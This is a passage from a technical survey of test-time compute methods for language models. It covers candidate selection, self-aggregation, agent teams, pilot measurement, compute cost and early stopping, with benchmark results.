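2. Start a new run in which the model sees the three edits and writes a test to tell them apart. The system shows it the result of that test on each edit and on the original code.
3. Let the model write further tests or choose an edit.

A random edit solved 45.8% of issues, and the selected edit solved 57.4%. Coverage, the share of issues that at least one edit solved, was 69.8%, so selection closed about half of the gap between random choice and coverage. Selection cost $132 of the experiment's $2,292 total. Asking the model to choose from all ten edits without running anything did worse than counting passed tests. Asking it to choose from the best three did better than counting, and letting it write new tests improved the result further.

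Counting passed tests shares a weakness with majority voting. If most runs misread the issue in the same way, edits based on that misreading will tend to pass more of the tests. The new tests in the second stage can help because the model writes them to expose differences among the remaining edits, but the first stage may already have eliminated a correct edit.

Ehrlich and colleagues also ran their selection step on a mixed pool of five edits per issue, one from their own system and one from each of the top four entries on the benchmark's leaderboard. Coverage rose to 80.8%. The selected edits solved 66.2% of issues, compared with 60.9% for random choice and 62.8% for the best entry alone. Selection therefore closed only 27% of the gap between random choice and coverage. The wrong edits were probably harder to recognise because each system had already selected or revised its own edits.

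Long logs can be summarized before judging. Buvanesh and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Pro make eight runs at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and compared summaries of the runs in random groups of four. Accuracy levelled off about 9 points below coverage. As with the smaller models, more judging continued to reduce variance but not bias.

A summary can also omit the evidence needed to tell a successful run from a failing one. In the database task, both agents reported that their check had passed. The failing run differed only in the indexes it had added to its copy of the database. If the summaries recorded only that the outputs matched, the two runs would look equally good, and repeating the judgment would not reveal the difference.

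Agents are not much better at choosing among their own runs. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* gave five models four runs per task and had each model compare its own runs in pairs. On search and coding tasks, the accuracy of the chosen runs was between 3 and 10 points below coverage. The table gives four of the ten results.

| Model and task | Single run | Chosen from four | Coverage |
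|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, search | 20.1% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, search | 26.6% | 32.7% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, code | 23.8% | 34.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 22.5% | 29.7% | 40.0% |

Selection closed between about a fifth of the gap (first row) and almost three quarters (third row), depending on the agent. On the search tasks, whose final answers a program can compare, a majority vote did slightly better than pairwise comparison for all five models. In a smaller test with up to 16 runs, pairwise comparison improved faster than voting in the larger pools, but a gap remained at every pool size.

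The same study found that GPT-5, used as an outside judge, generally did worse than the models judging themselves. The researchers suggest that a model understands its own way of working better than an outsider does. Another possible explanation is that GPT-5 was too strict. Even with only one run, when there was nothing to choose between, DeepSeek-R1's score on search fell from 20.1% to 7.0% when GPT-5 judged it, evidently because GPT-5 rejected correct runs and each rejection counted as a failure. A judge that is too strict could still rank runs well if it had to pick one, so this result does not contradict the gains that Buvanesh and colleagues found with a stronger outside judge.

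A system can also judge single actions instead of whole runs. Kwok and colleagues had an agent propose several actions at each step and carry out only the highest-scoring one. With nine proposals per step instead of one, the success rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7% on TauBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and from 49.8% to 54.3% on Terminal-Bench. This method suits agents whose actions are hard to undo, because the rejected proposals never take effect. But the judge has to predict where an action will lead, while a judge of complete runs can inspect the result.

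## Writing a new answer from several candidates

Voting, scoring and judging can only select an answer already in the pool. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) measures how often this limit matters, using three models and 16 responses to each of 150 questions. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the pool contained a correct answer in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect selector could not have fixed the other 57%.

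Instead of choosing one candidate, a system can put several into one prompt and have a model write a new answer. The model may give a correct answer that would have lost a majority vote, or combine correct steps from different attempts. It may also replace a correct majority answer with a wrong one.

*Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a new solution that combines steps from two candidates. The problem asks for the sum of the divisors of 9! that end in 1. One candidate used a standard formula to factorise 9! as 2⁷ × 3⁴ × 5 × 7. Another included the observation that no even number ends in 1, which was missing from the other three candidates. The new solution used both steps and narrowed the divisors to the ten that are products of 3s and 7s. Three of these (1, 21 and 81) end in 1, so the answer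 is 103.

### Recursive self-aggregation

A prompt can hold only a few long solutions, and Venkatraman and colleagues found that showing the model more than three at once added little on most tasks. Their method, recursive self-aggregation (RSA), therefore works through a large pool of solutions in small random groups.

1. Sample N solutions independently to form the first pool.
2. Draw K different solutions at random from the pool.
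3. Give the model the problem and these K solutions, and have it write an improved one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are N new solutions, which replace the old pool.
5. After a fixed number of rounds, return a random solution from the last pool or take a majority vote over it.

With N = K = 1, this is self-refinement, in which a model keeps revising a single answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 with N = 16, K = 4, ten rounds and the final answer chosen at random. SuperGPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

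| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 43.9% | 27.2% | 49.6% | 41.9% |
| Self-refinement, ten rounds | 53.3% | 39.2% | 51.4% | 43.5% |
| Majority vote over 160 answers | 68.3% | 35.0% | not applicable | 48.2% |
| One new answer from four candidates | 56.5% | 36.2% | 51.9% | 45.9% |
| RSA | 73.2% | 47.6% | 56.7% | 47.4% |

Voting and RSA generated about the same number of solutions, but RSA used more computation because each call after the first round also included four solutions in its input. On AIME, voting alone achieved most of the gain. RSA's advantage was much larger on HMMT, and it also works for programs, which can't be compared by voting. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on ARC-AGI-2's visual puzzles from 37.8% to 59.3%.

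Each solution appears, on average, in K of the next round's prompts, so a correct one can spread through the pool. If one of 16 solutions is correct and K = 4, about four prompts will include it, and the chance that none does is 0.75¹⁶, or about 1%. If the model adopts it in half of those prompts, the next pool has about two correct solutions. If that number keeps doubling, correct solutions will fill a pool of 16 in four rounds and a pool of 128 in seven. Venkatraman and colleagues likewise found that RSA needs more rounds or larger groups to reach its best accuracy with a larger pool, but that this accuracy is higher because the pool has higher coverage.

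### Training a model to aggregate

Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches a model to answer from the problem alone. In Venkatraman and colleagues' tests, this training made RSA less accurate on four of five benchmarks. When half of the training prompts also included four candidate solutions, RSA was more accurate on four of the five than with the original model.

Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained Qwen3-1.7B as a separate aggregator, AggLM, which reads eight solutions and writes a new answer. Training rewarded it for correct answers. The training data included every set of solutions in which the majority answer was wrong, and half as many in which it was right. On AIME 2025, AggLM scored 50.0% with this mix, 46.1% when trained only on sets with wrong majorities, and 46.7% when trained on all the sets. Without training, it scored 44.9%.

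| Method, with eight candidates | Qwen3-1.7B on AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B on HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 35.7% | 46.0% |
| Majority vote | 45.9% | 56.4% |
| Best-of-8, reward model with 72 billion parameters | 40.4% | 46.2% |
| Untrained aggregator (1.7B) | 44.9% | 57.6% |
| AggLM (1.7B) | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Coverage | 61.4% | 65.5% |

In the last column, a small model improved on the answers of a larger one. Qwen3-1.7B solves only 22.8% of the HMMT problems by itself, so AggLM must have relied heavily on the candidates. Its lead over voting was largest when the most common answer had few votes, and disappeared when most candidates agreed. Writing the new answer took about 3,000 tokens, while solving the problem again from scratch took more than 10,000.

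Most earlier methods trained only the aggregation step, but later projects also train the generator to write candidates that are useful for aggregation. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains one model both to produce candidates and to aggregate them. *SPIRAL* (2026) rewards whole sets of attempts. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of RSA that keeps prompts short by passing on only the end of each reasoning trace. The model's developers added aggregation examples to the training data because ordinary data, with one problem and one solution per example, rarely contain any.

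### Condensing the attempts first

Another way to keep prompts short is to summarise the attempts. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, call their method Parallel-Distill-Refine:

1. Write several drafts in parallel.
2. Condense them into a short text that records agreements, contradictions, intermediate results and open questions. Alternatively, keep only a few of the drafts.
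3. Write new drafts from the problem and this text, without the earlier drafts.
4. Repeat with fewer drafts each time, and return the single draft of the last round.

The main benefit of this parallel method is a shorter wait. On AIME 2024, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 90.6% with it and 90.4% with 17 rounds of self-refinement. Both used about 442,000 tokens in total, but self-refinement had to generate all of them in sequence, while the longest sequence of dependent steps in the parallel method took 172,000 tokens.

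How the drafts are condensed can matter more than the number of tokens. With o3-mini on AIME 2025 at the largest budget, summarizing the drafts gave 83.5% accuracy. Keeping two drafts that the model had rated highly gave 75.4% or 77.9%, depending on whether all the new drafts shared the same two. Keeping two random drafts gave 72.1%. The differences were smaller with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Training a model to use the draft-and-condense method also helps. Madaan and colleagues continued training an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through reinforcement learning, with half of each batch in the draft-and-condense format. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 with the method rose from 65.8% to 70.4%.

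### Combining, choosing or starting again

A model that writes a correct answer after reading only wrong ones may have combined their good parts or solved the problem from scratch. Zhao and colleagues give an example, a geometry problem for which earlier attempts had produced answers such as 15, 28 and 508. AggLM calculated the correct answer, 510, wrote that it matched none of the earlier ones, and kept it after much hesitation. They describe this as combining useful strategies, but the published reasoning looks at least as much like a fresh solution.

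Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, ran the missing comparison between answering a problem after reading four candidates and trying it again without them. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 did both, with the same output limit, on 60 problems from AIME and HMMT 2025. Farmanfarmaian used the answer key only to sort the sets of candidates and mark the results.

| Correct candidates among the four | New answer from candidates | Fresh attempt | Majority vote |
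|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| One | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

In the first row, reading the wrong candidates did more harm than good. Without the column for fresh attempts, the 15.5% would look like evidence that the model had combined candidates. Aggregation seems most useful in the second row, where it often found a correct answer that voting missed, although its lead over a fresh attempt was not statistically significant in the study's test. In the third row, voting did at least as well as aggregation and needed no further call to the model.

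These results come from one small, untrained aggregator, and only about 20 problems decided the comparison in the first row. Farmanfarmaian also cut each candidate off at its first answer, which removed any later corrections.

Copying probably explains part of the harm. On AIME, when all the candidates were wrong and the new answer was also wrong, the new answer matched a candidate's answer 84.5% of the time. Fresh attempts, made without seeing the candidates, matched 37.1% of the time. The model also did less work of its own after reading wrong candidates, writing about 1,700 tokens, compared with 8,300 in a fresh attempt. Solutions to unrelated problems also lowered accuracy, by 16 points, so the harm did not depend entirely on the candidates being relevant to the problem.

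The model can combine partial results from different candidates when a task requires it. In an artificial task, the answer was the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong candidate. The model succeeded 76.7% of the time when given the full candidates, and never when given only their final answers or no candidates at all. How often the model combines partial results on ordinary mathematics problems is unknown.

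*PoTRE* (2026) looked only at tasks where wrong answers had outvoted a correct one. The model that wrote the final answer recovered the correct one in 22% to 41% of these tasks, depending on the model used.

Combining candidates can help more when an answer can be partly right. *KARL* (2026) trains agents to answer questions that often have no single short answer. On PMBench, one of its benchmarks, 23.7% of the answers written from five attempts were better than any of the five. Gains shrank beyond 15 attempts, perhaps because the prompt became too long.

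### Errors that spread through the pool

A wrong solution that looks convincing can spread through RSA's pool just as a correct one does. Buvanesh and colleagues ran ten rounds of RSA with GPT-OSS-20B on programming problems. Increasing the pool from 8 to 128 solutions used about 16 times as much computation and lowered final accuracy by 6 points.

On one problem, part of the decline came from responses that failed because they tried to call a testing tool that did not exist, although the instructions required a complete program. The share of these responses grew from 5.8% at the start to 40% at the end with a pool of 128, but they stayed rare with a pool of eight. At a rate of 5.8%, 62% of pools of eight would start without any such response, while almost every pool of 128 would contain several to copy. Scoring the pool with the judging method SCORPIO after each round and dropping the worse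 half reversed the decline.

Madaan and colleagues tested the effect of errors by controlling which drafts went into the next round. Accuracy rose when they passed on only correct drafts and fell sharply when they passed on only wrong ones, especially for o3-mini, which was apparently worse at detecting the mistakes.

In a further test, the method got more drafts and another round on four AIME questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash usually missed. Two questions had three correct drafts among the first 32. Success on one rose from 7 to 10 runs out of 16, and on the other it stayed at 3. The other two questions had no correct drafts. Success on one fell from one run to none, and on the other it stayed at none. The sample is tiny, but it gives no evidence that extra rounds can produce a correct answer from wrong drafts.

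Repeated aggregation also makes the pool more uniform. Venkatraman and colleagues measured variety by the distance between the solutions' embeddings. It rose after the first round, then fell steadily, and faster with larger groups. The pool's coverage hardly changed on mathematics, but it dropped by 6% to 8% on programming problems, so some correct programs were lost before aggregation could reproduce them in more candidates.

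### Agents that share findings while they work

In all these methods, an attempt must finish before another can use it. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026), agents exchange results while they work. Several copies of one model receive the same task, with no leader or assigned roles. Each claims a different approach, then posts its results and failures to a shared log. An agent should adopt another's approach only if it is clearly better, and should keep some variation of its own.

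The main test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 games whose rules the agents have to discover by playing. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra succeed easily on these games, so the researchers chose a weaker one to leave room for improvement. A game counts as solved if any agent finishes it.

| Agents | Independent | Communicating | Independent agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
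| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

A team of three therefore matched roughly 12 independent agents, and a team of five matched more than 30. Most of the five-agent team's lead came from two games. The success rate rose from 40% to 100% in one, and from zero in 64 single runs to 65% in the other. Teams used nearly twice as many tokens as the same number of independent agents, but an independent group large enough to match a team would have used about four to five times the team's tokens.

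Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. Suppose a task needs m improvements in sequence, and agent i takes time $X_{ij}$ to find improvement j. Then

$$T_{\text{independent}}=\min_i\sum_{j=1}^{m}X_{ij},\qquad T_{\text{team}}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i X_{ij}$$

If one agent needs 1, 5 and 2 hours for three improvements and another needs 4, 1 and 6, the faster one finishes alone in 8 hours. If they share each improvement as soon as one of them finds it, they finish in 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 hours. The model assumes that agents can recognise an improvement, that sharing takes no time, and that agents keep searching in different directions, because agents that all follow the same idea duplicate each other's work.

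In one packing task, three Sonnet agents built on each other's ideas to write a program that fits irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. The first proposed placing each piece where it touches the most occupied cells, but its version was slow. The second rebuilt the idea from the first agent's message alone and made a wider search practical, and the third added a bonus for touching the walls. The best of 20 team runs scored 0.945, compared with 0.883 for the best of 60 single-agent runs and 0.894 for the previous record.

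On ARC-AGI-3, independent agents did better than teams at low compute, up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent, while coordination overhead still held the teams back. On two of the games, five agents sharing one agent's normal allowance of moves did worse than a single agent with the full allowance.

The advantage also disappeared where agents had no clear measure of progress. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose official tests run only after the agents finish, a single attempt succeeded 52.5% of the time and a team of two succeeded 60.7% of the time. At least one of two independent agents succeeded 62.4% of the time, but this figure is coverage, which doesn't require choosing between the two results. The team delivered a single result, so it may be no worse in practice.

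Other studies of communication are less encouraging. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) let agents working under a lead agent message each other. Results did not improve for the two stronger models and fell by 4 to 7 points for the weakest. Most messages were reports to the lead, which already received each worker's outcome. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found 1,913 records of group work in which agents agreed too early or followed the majority without checking the answer. In 571 records, an early answer or a dominant agent set the group's direction, and later rounds did not change it.

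## Measuring a sampling system and dividing its compute

An engineer who wants better answers can draw more candidates, choose among them more carefully or run a stronger model. The right choice depends on whether the current system fails to generate correct answers or generates them but fails to choose them. A small pilot can measure this before anyone pays for a larger system.

### Running a pilot

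1. Collect at least a hundred problems from the intended use, each with a trustworthy way to mark answers. Set a third of them aside.
2. Draw the same number of candidates for every remaining problem, for example 50. Save the text, extracted answers, scores, token counts and running times.
3. Mark every candidate with the trusted check, which the selection rule must not see.
4. For each N up to 50, calculate pass@1, coverage, vote accuracy and best-of-N accuracy, and plot them on one chart.
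5. Put an interval around each curve by resampling the problems.
6. Choose the settings, then measure the chosen system once on the problems set aside. Its pilot score will be a little too high, because the engineer picked the settings that did best there.

The experiments in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* follow much of this design, with 50 programs per task and every smaller N calculated from the same saved pool. For best-of-N, this calculation is exact. Rank the n saved candidates from the highest score to the lowest, and let $z_r$ be 1 if the candidate at rank r is correct and 0 otherwise. That candidate wins a group of k only if the other k − 1 members all rank below it, so the average accuracy over all groups is

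$$\text{best-of-}k=\sum_{r=1}^{n-k+1} z_r\,\frac{\binom{n-r}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

In the eight-candidate word problem, suppose again that the scorer overrates the wrong candidate c6, so the two correct ones rank second and third.

| k | Coverage | Best-of-k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 46% | 39% |
| 3 | 64% | 45% |
| 4 | 79% | 43% |
| 6 | 96% | 25% |
| 8 | 100% | 0% |

The full curve shows that the scorer helps with small pools and fails with large ones, although the result at k = 8 alone would make it look useless.

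Confidence intervals have to come from resampling the problems, because a different set of problems could give quite different results even with many candidates per problem. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* draws a new set of problems at random with replacement, recalculates the accuracy, repeats this 10,000 times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. With 100 problems and an accuracy of 48%, the interval is about 10 percentage points either way.

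Comparing two rules on the same problems is more precise than comparing them on separate sets. Suppose best-of-N solves 12 problems that the vote misses, and the vote solves 5 that best-of-N misses. Best-of-N then leads by 7 points, with an interval from about −1 to 15. Treating the results as coming from separate sets of problems would widen the margin of error from about 8 points to 14. Even the narrower interval includes zero, so this pilot would need more problems to show which rule is better.

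### Reading the curves

Two invented systems have the same accuracy when they answer once, but they need different improvements.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 30% | 30% |
| Selection accuracy | 48% | 34% |
| Coverage | 88% | 36% |
| Selection gap | 40 points | 2 points |
| Share of the possible gain achieved | 31% | 67% |
| Correct candidates in pools that contain any | 34% | 83% |

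The last row is pass@1 divided by coverage. System A usually produces a correct answer among wrong ones. A perfect selector would add 40 points, while more candidates could raise coverage by at most 12 points. The engineer should therefore work on selection by fixing answer extraction, comparing step-score rules or trying another verifier. Drawing more candidates will not improve the vote's accuracy if it has levelled off.

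For System B, a perfect selector would add only two points, because on 64% of problems none of the candidates is correct. The engineer should read some of these failures, first checking for mistakes in the answer key and then counting the different answers in each pool. If all 50 candidates give the same one or two wrong answers, a higher temperature, different prompts or a second model may help. If they give 50 different wrong answers, the pool already has variety, and the system probably needs a better generator.

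For systems that select with tests, *Fewer Bits, More Tries* divides the failures further. The pool may contain no correct program, the tests may give a correct and a wrong program identical results, or the selection rule may misuse results that distinguish them. In the paper's runs with 500 candidates and model-written tests, 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks had no correct program in the pool, so no selection method could have solved them. On BigCodeBench, many correct and wrong programs got identical results, so better tests are the main way to improve selection there.

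### Checking the score and the tests

An engineer can detect over-optimisation by plotting the average score and the accuracy of the returned answers against N. If the score keeps rising while accuracy falls, N is too large for that scorer. Pools of 50 answers will not show a decline that begins at 400, so an engineer who plans to use large pools should draw at least the planned number of answers for some problems.

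Tests used for selection need a similar check. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* selects programs with one set of tests and scores them with another. If the same tests did both, every wrong program that passed them would count as a success. BigCodeBench does not officially divide its tests, so the researchers split each task's tests into a visible group and a hidden one. Where no second set exists, an expert can examine a random sample of accepted answers. If the expert checks 100 answers and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

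### What a returned answer costs

A full account of the resources a sampling system uses includes the tokens the generator produces, the tokens the verifier processes and produces, the memory, and the time until the user gets an answer. The number of candidates is a poor measure of this total.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, give a simple formula for the first two. A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If the same model writes S solutions and then V written checks of each, the total cost, in units of one solution, is

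$$C(S,V)=S(1+\lambda V)$$

where λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. With λ = 2, eight solutions with 32 checks each cost 8 × 65 = 520, as much as a vote over 520 solutions. If the verifier has a tenth of the generator's parameters, λ shrinks by a factor of ten and the cost is about 59.

This formula leaves out the text that a verifier reads. *CAPS* (Lin, Xing and colleagues, 2026) points out that a verifier has to read two complete solutions for every pairwise judgement. Although reading is faster per token than writing, because the hardware can process the whole text at once, there can be far more to read. Comparing all pairs among 16 solutions of 5,000 tokens means reading 1.2 million tokens, fifteen times the 80,000 that the generator wrote.

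With search, token use can also depend on the PRM. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, found that one PRM led to almost twice as many tokens as another with the same generator and nominal budget. The two PRMs were trained on solutions of different lengths, which may have biased them toward different lengths. Comparisons should therefore use measured tokens instead of N.

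All the candidates share one copy of the model's weights in memory, but each needs its own cache of intermediate results, which grows with every token. Drawing eight candidates from a small model can therefore take far less memory than drawing one from a large model.

Parallel candidates can also add surprisingly little delay. To write the next token, the hardware has to move all the weights from memory to the processor, and it can use them for many candidates once they arrive. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* gives an approximate formula for the time per token when B responses run together:

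$$\tau(B)\approx\frac{bP}{\beta}\,\max\left\{1,\frac{B}{B_\star}\right\},\qquad B_\star=\frac{bF}{2\beta}$$

Here b is the number of bytes per weight, β is the memory bandwidth and F is the number of operations per second. In a batch of up to $B_\star$ responses, moving the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, so an extra response adds almost no time. For 16-bit weights, $B_\star$ is about 295 on Nvidia's H100 processor. One user's eight candidates are far below that limit. If 40 users draw eight each, the total of 320 exceeds it, and extra candidates slow everyone down.

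Real systems are slower than the formula predicts. For a 7-billion-parameter model on MBPP+, four parallel attempts took 1.35 times as long as one, and eight took 1.73 times as long. A group of attempts is also not finished until its longest response is complete.

### More candidates or more verification

Singhi and colleagues used their formula to compare majority voting with best-of-N selection by a generative verifier that averages several written verdicts per solution. With 32 verdicts per solution, best-of-N reached the same accuracy as voting with only a quarter as many solutions. But when they included the compute used to generate the verdicts, best-of-N needed eight times as much compute as voting. The table shows how this varied between models, with gains measured relative to majority voting's best result.

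| Model and test | Compute needed to match the vote | Larger budget | Gain at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 128 times | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | Almost double |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |

Most of these gains are small for the compute they take. The MATH tests used 128 problems, so 3.8% is at most about five problems, and 2.5% of the 30 AIME problems is less than one. Verification is easier to justify on hard problems, where the correct answer is often in the minority. On the hardest level of MATH, the Llama verifier improved on voting by up to 30% in relative terms.

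The quality of the verifier also affects how to divide the compute. A model trained to write verdicts reached the same accuracy as one without that training, using as little as a sixteenth of the compute. The comparison does not apply to scorers that read a solution once and output a number, which use much less compute than writing 32 critiques.

For systems that use generative verification, Singhi and colleagues fitted power laws to the best division of a compute budget C. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of verdicts per solution as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the compute, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. These exponents come from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, but experiments with other models also favoured increasing solutions faster than verdicts.

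When a task's answers can be compared, it is reasonable to start with a vote, add a scorer that needs little compute if it beats the vote in the pilot, and use written verification once the vote's accuracy has levelled off and the remaining problems justify the extra compute. When answers cannot be compared, the choice is between verifiers from the start.

### A small model many times or a large model once

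*Fewer Bits, More Tries* compared eight parallel attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with one attempt by the 32-billion-parameter version. Among the small model's programs that passed the visible tests, the system returned the one to which the model gave the highest average token probability. The last two columns show how many times faster the small model ran on an Nvidia B200 and how many times less energy it used.

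| Benchmark | 7B, eight attempts | 32B, one attempt | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 77.8% | 77.9% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| HumanEval+ | 89.4% | 85.1% | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.5% | 27.1% | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| BigCodeBench | 62.7% | 56.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The small model matched the large one on MBPP+ and beat it on the other three benchmarks, although its lead on LiveCodeBench amounts to less than one problem out of 175. Its peak memory use was 22 gigabytes, compared with 73 for the large model. But the small model's program was selected using tests, while the large model generated only one program. The result is useful to someone whose computer cannot hold the large model, but it does not show that the small model is better when both can use the tests.

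The advantage mostly disappears without supplied tests. When a compressed version of the 7B model wrote its own tests and made eight attempts, it scored 1.1 to 3.9 points below the large model's single attempt. On BigCodeBench, 50 attempts reached 53.5% with self-written tests and 67.9% with supplied ones.

Repeated sampling makes up for a small model's unreliability, but not for its inability to solve some problems. On BigCodeBench, the 7B model was 8.7 points behind the 32B model with one attempt, but its coverage was only 1.4 points lower after 50 attempts. On LiveCodeBench, its coverage was still 5.7 points lower after 50 attempts. An engineer can compare two models' coverage curves in a pilot to see whether more samples would close the gap.

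The hardware also limits how many attempts are worth making. On two Apple laptop chips, every smaller model that matched a 14B model within four attempts was faster and used less energy, but a 3B model that needed 16 attempts was slower than the 14B model. On the M3 Max, four attempts by a 27B model compressed to one bit per weight took longer than one attempt by the uncompressed model, but on the M5 Pro they were about 1.6 times faster.

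Liu and colleagues report a more striking contrast in mathematics. With the best combination of search method and PRM, Llama-3.2-3B scored 75.6% on MATH-500, compared with 71.4% for a single answer from Llama-3.1-405B. On AIME 2024, the small model solved nine of the 30 problems and the large model solved seven. The small model used about 28% less compute to produce its answers. A 1B model with a budget of 512 also scored slightly higher than the 405B model on MATH-500, at 72.2%, but solved only three AIME problems.

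These results depend on a good scorer, which may be larger than the generator. Qwen2.5-7B reached 91.0% on MATH-500 with a 72-billion-parameter PRM and 88.0% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Loading a 72B scorer removes the memory advantage of a small generator. PRMs also transferred poorly between generators, and with some of them search did worse than a plain vote. The gains shrank as the generator improved. The best method raised Llama-3.2-1B from 26.0% to 66.2%, but Qwen2.5-72B only from 83.8% to 91.8%. Voting alone raised the larger model to 87.2%.

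A system can also choose the model and the amount of sampling separately for each question. *UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that picks among six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and up to 64 parallel samples per step. It predicts the value of each combination from the question's text and adds a bonus for combinations it has rarely tried. After each answer, it updates the prediction using correctness, the verifier's score and the compute used. Learning from correctness requires some questions with known answers. A verifier that overrates certain answers would also distort the choice of model.

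### Many short runs or one long run

Sixteen parallel runs of 10,000 tokens can take little longer than one, if the hardware has spare capacity. A single run of 160,000 tokens takes at least sixteen times as long as one of these runs, but it lets the model build on and correct its earlier work. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy in mathematics rose logarithmically with the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling added roughly the same amount.

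Liu and colleagues compared guided short runs with models trained to reason at length, all with about 7 billion parameters.

| System | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, one short run | 76.8% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, guided by a 72B PRM | 91.0% | 36.7% |
| Satori-Qwen-7B, one long run | 83.6% | 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one long run | 92.4% | 63.3% |

Guided sampling beat several early reasoning models, including Satori, but on the harder test it scored far below the model trained on 800,000 solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Good training in long reasoning appears to give a model methods that sampling from an ordinary model rarely produces. Sampling can also improve the trained model. Liu and colleagues raised its AIME score to 83.3% by sampling many answers and selecting one.

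Longer runs eventually stop helping. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 gained from extra tokens only up to the longest runs used in their training. Beyond that length, parallel runs could still use more compute. According to Tillman, laboratories have begun building models within the past year that keep improving well past their training lengths, though perhaps only in some subjects. An old rule about when to switch from longer runs to more runs may therefore be wrong for a new model. The pilot can test several length limits and compare them with parallel runs that use the same total number of tokens.

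### Stopping early

With a fixed N, easy problems get as much compute as hard ones. Snell and colleagues matched the performance of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute by adapting the method to each problem's difficulty. Stopping sampling early has a similar effect and doesn't require a separate estimate of difficulty.

A vote can stop as soon as the remaining candidates cannot change the winner. If the limit is 40 candidates and the vote after 25 is 21 to 3, the leader is ahead by 18 with only 15 candidates left. Stopping there avoids generating those 15 and returns the same answer.

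A looser rule stops when the leader is probably the model's most common answer. Consider only the top two answers, with a and b votes, and assume at first that every split between them is equally likely. The probability that the leader is truly more common is then

$$\frac{1}{B(a+1,b+1)}\int_{1/2}^{1}q^{a}(1-q)^{b}\,dq$$

where q is the leader's share of the votes for those two answers and B is the constant that makes the total probability 1. At four votes to none this is 97%, so a system with a 95% threshold would stop. In the eight-candidate example, where 20 leads 18 by three votes to two, it is only 66%, and sampling would continue. Testing the rule after every candidate raises the chance of stopping too soon, so a cautious engineer would set a higher threshold. A settled vote can still be wrong.

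Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* that waiting for each vote before drawing the next candidate, as these rules require, prevents the hardware from generating candidates in parallel. Drawing them in batches of, say, eight is a compromise that allows some parallelism and still checks the vote between batches.

Their own method, self-truncated best-of-N, starts all the candidates together and drops all but one near the beginning:

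1. Generate N responses in parallel until no two are identical.
2. Continue for 20 more tokens. At each token, summarise how each response's hidden states change from layer to layer, and find the response whose summary is closest to the others.
3. Keep the response that was closest most often, delete the rest and finish only that one.

In one example from Wang and colleagues, all five responses had diverged from one another by token 18, and the finished response had 359 tokens. If all five had run to that length, full best-of-N would have generated 1,795 tokens, compared with 511 for their method. They report that the method matches the accuracy of full best-of-N with 70% to 80% less compute and half the delay.

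Like voting, the method favours responses that resemble the others, so it should also fail when most responses make the same mistake. In the early version of the paper, it scored slightly below full best-of-N on MATH, and a longer window helped there, probably because the solutions were longer. The experiments used ordinary instruction-tuned models. Choosing after 38 tokens would be riskier with reasoning models, which can write tens of thousands of tokens and change direction several times.

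Other methods wait for more evidence. Speculative rejection, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes, ends weak candidates during generation while trying to keep those that a reward model will score highly. Huang and colleagues drop a path only when it can no longer win. If a path has an average score of v over its first j steps, and the search allows at most H steps, it ends the path when

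$$\frac{jv+(H-j)}{H}<V_{\max}$$

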